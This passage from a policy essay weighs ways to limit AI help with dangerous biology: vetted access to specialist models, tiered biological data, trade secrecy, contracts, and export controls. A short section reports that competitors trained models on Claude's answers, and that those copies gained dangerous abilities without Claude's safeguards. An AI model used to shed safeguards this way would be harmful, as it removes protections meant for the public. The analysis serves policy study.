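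These rules keep a capable model away from anonymous users. They don't restrict the knowledge it was trained on, and anyone can download OpenAI's free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. The protection may also be brief, since three months later a general model roughly matched GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on one test of unpublished protocols. If general models, which far more people use, keep catching up, they will need similar safeguards.

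Access restrictions hinder legitimate research mainly at small and unaffiliated groups. A drug company has lawyers and security staff to complete an application, whereas a three-person laboratory may not. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories in October 2026. But OpenAI limits that plan to American universities and doesn't let its members build the model into their own software. Approval for one laboratory doesn't cover the rest of its university, and a scientist working independently has no obvious way to get access.

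Vetting would probably stop someone with a false name and no laboratory. It would be less useful against the bird flu researcher, who worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. An organisation's credentials don't reveal what each of its scientists will do, so in practice the company has to decide which institutions and countries it trusts.

### Tiers for biological data

Data owners can impose limits too. A 2026 proposal in the journal Science would sort biological data into tiers by how much they could help a model gain dangerous abilities. Most data would stay open, and only vetted users could get the most sensitive data. Laboratories already do something similar when they take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs.

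A tier system can do little about data that people have already copied, so it would work best for new results. It would also have to restrict the data themselves, since users could otherwise give them to a model directly. If the rules covered only public databases, they would not apply to a company that licensed its records privately.

Scientists would lose time applying for access, and some would find it harder to check each other's results. How much this matters depends on how accurately reviewers classify the data. If 20 of 10,000 datasets are dangerous, reviewers who catch all 20 but wrongly restrict 1% of the others will restrict about 100 harmless datasets, five for every dangerous one. Some of the 100 might be useful for making vaccines. An appeals process would help, though it would need reviewers who understood the subject.

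### Secrecy for profit

Trade-secret law already keeps much industrial know-how out of public view, but legislators didn't design it to stop people from making weapons. It can protect a harmless beer recipe but not a dangerous result that a university has published.

The owner of a secret process can also sell it, license it to a factory abroad, share it with a supplier or train a model on it, unless another law forbids this. A company will do so whenever that is more profitable than secrecy. Qimonda's memory technology, for example, reached CXMT after Qimonda went bankrupt. A safety argument that relies on companies keeping their know-how secret therefore depends on business decisions that could soon change.

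Courts can punish people who steal know-how, and have punished several former chip engineers, but usually after the information has left the company. Discovering the same know-how independently is legal, even with a model's help.

This secrecy also slows legitimate researchers, who routinely repeat failures that a company has already recorded. Makers of biosimilars spend years rediscovering a process. If companies published more of their manufacturing files, as Price and Rai want, some medicines would become cheaper, but more production know-how could also end up in any model's training data. Most of it would be useful only for making medicines, but somebody would have to check for exceptions. So far, the debates about drug prices and AI safety have mostly been separate.

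### Contracts and leaks

When a company gives its records to an AI developer, a contract normally sets what the developer may do with them. A brewery might let a developer train a private model on its logs but not use them in a model sold to other breweries. OpenAI doesn't train its models on enterprise customers' data by default, but a customer can agree to other terms.

Contracts like this protect the owner's commercial interest and bind only the people who sign them. If both sides agree to share something hazardous, the contract won't stop them. Negotiating these contracts can also delay research for months, and the terms may prevent scientists from publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work.

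Deleting the records at the end of a contract doesn't delete what a model has learned from them. A fine-tuned model may repeat a distinctive passage word for word. It may also respond differently to records it has seen, which can reveal that a particular record was in the training data. Even ordinary advice can reveal a company's methods. If a brewery's model keeps recommending an unusual fermentation temperature, a customer can guess that the brewery uses it. Developers can reduce these leaks by removing sensitive entries or adding noise during training, but this may make the model less accurate.

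What a model has learned can also spread to other models. Anthropic says that several Chinese AI companies have trained their own models on Claude's answers without permission. In its own research, Anthropic found that a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities even when the answers contained little about dangerous subjects. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain about these competitors, but a specialist model trained on private data could be copied in the same way.

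Users also leak information by typing it into AI systems. Anthropic reports that three of the Chinese companies fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including sensitive material from large multinationals. An engineer who pasted in a failed batch record might not have known that a second AI company would receive it.

Protecting secrets can also make misuse harder to detect. A drug company may want its AI supplier to delete every conversation immediately so that nobody can steal it. But Anthropic considers keeping some data necessary to detect misuse, since a single harmless-looking question reveals little about a project. A supplier that keeps records can investigate a suspicious customer, but it also accumulates other companies' know-how, which would be valuable to a thief.

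### Disrupt programmes or restrict models?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments should concentrate on making it harder for a weapons programme to acquire expertise and fit its stages together. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she recommends stronger export controls, and wants rich countries to help those with weak controls improve them. A secret programme that can't buy what it wants has to assemble equipment and materials from several sources, and these may not work well together. It then needs extra experiments, which expose more gaps in its knowledge. Chinese chip makers had the same trouble when they had to replace a machine named in a recipe.

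She also wants to add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Inspections could be useful even if they caught no one, because the threat of a visit has been enough to disrupt past programmes.

She thinks regulation should not be the first response to the possibility that a new technology will be misused. In her view, fear has often driven such rules, and several biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were expensive and ineffective. She wants bodies such as the US National Academies to study what scientists can do with AI, and where they get stuck, before governments restrict it. Export controls also regulate technology, so her objection seems to be to rules made without that kind of evidence.

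Others want to restrict models and data now. Anthropic strengthened the filters on its recent models because it could no longer be sure that they wouldn't help with dangerous research. The proposal in Science would control sensitive data before anyone has shown that a model trained on that data has caused harm.

One argument for acting early is that trials like Active Site's go out of date quickly, so a government that waited for a good trial would always be regulating old models. This is a strong argument for temporary precautions on the most capable models, but a weaker one for permanent limits on data, because a dataset doesn't change while researchers study it, although new models may make better use of it.

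The two sides also have different users in mind. Export controls and inspections mostly affect states and organised programmes, which need equipment and leave traces. They would do much less to stop a few people with an ordinary laboratory and an AI model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is less worried about such people because she expects them to fail for lack of expertise. Her policy leaves a gap if she is wrong, but strict limits on models would burden thousands of scientists to stop people who, if she is right, were unlikely to succeed.

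In principle, governments could do both. If a model can teach someone the missing skills, then controlling access to it is one way to disrupt the acquisition of expertise, which is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants. She doubts that models can teach these skills, so the policy disagreement is largely about the evidence on whether they can.

AI companies already hold much of the evidence she asks for in their models' conversations with working scientists. Anthropic has published five examples that it chose. Independent researchers could learn far more from a random sample, including how often the advice was wrong and whether the scientist noticed. But many of those scientists work for companies that were promised confidentiality, and their questions may contain know-how that their employers are trying to protect.
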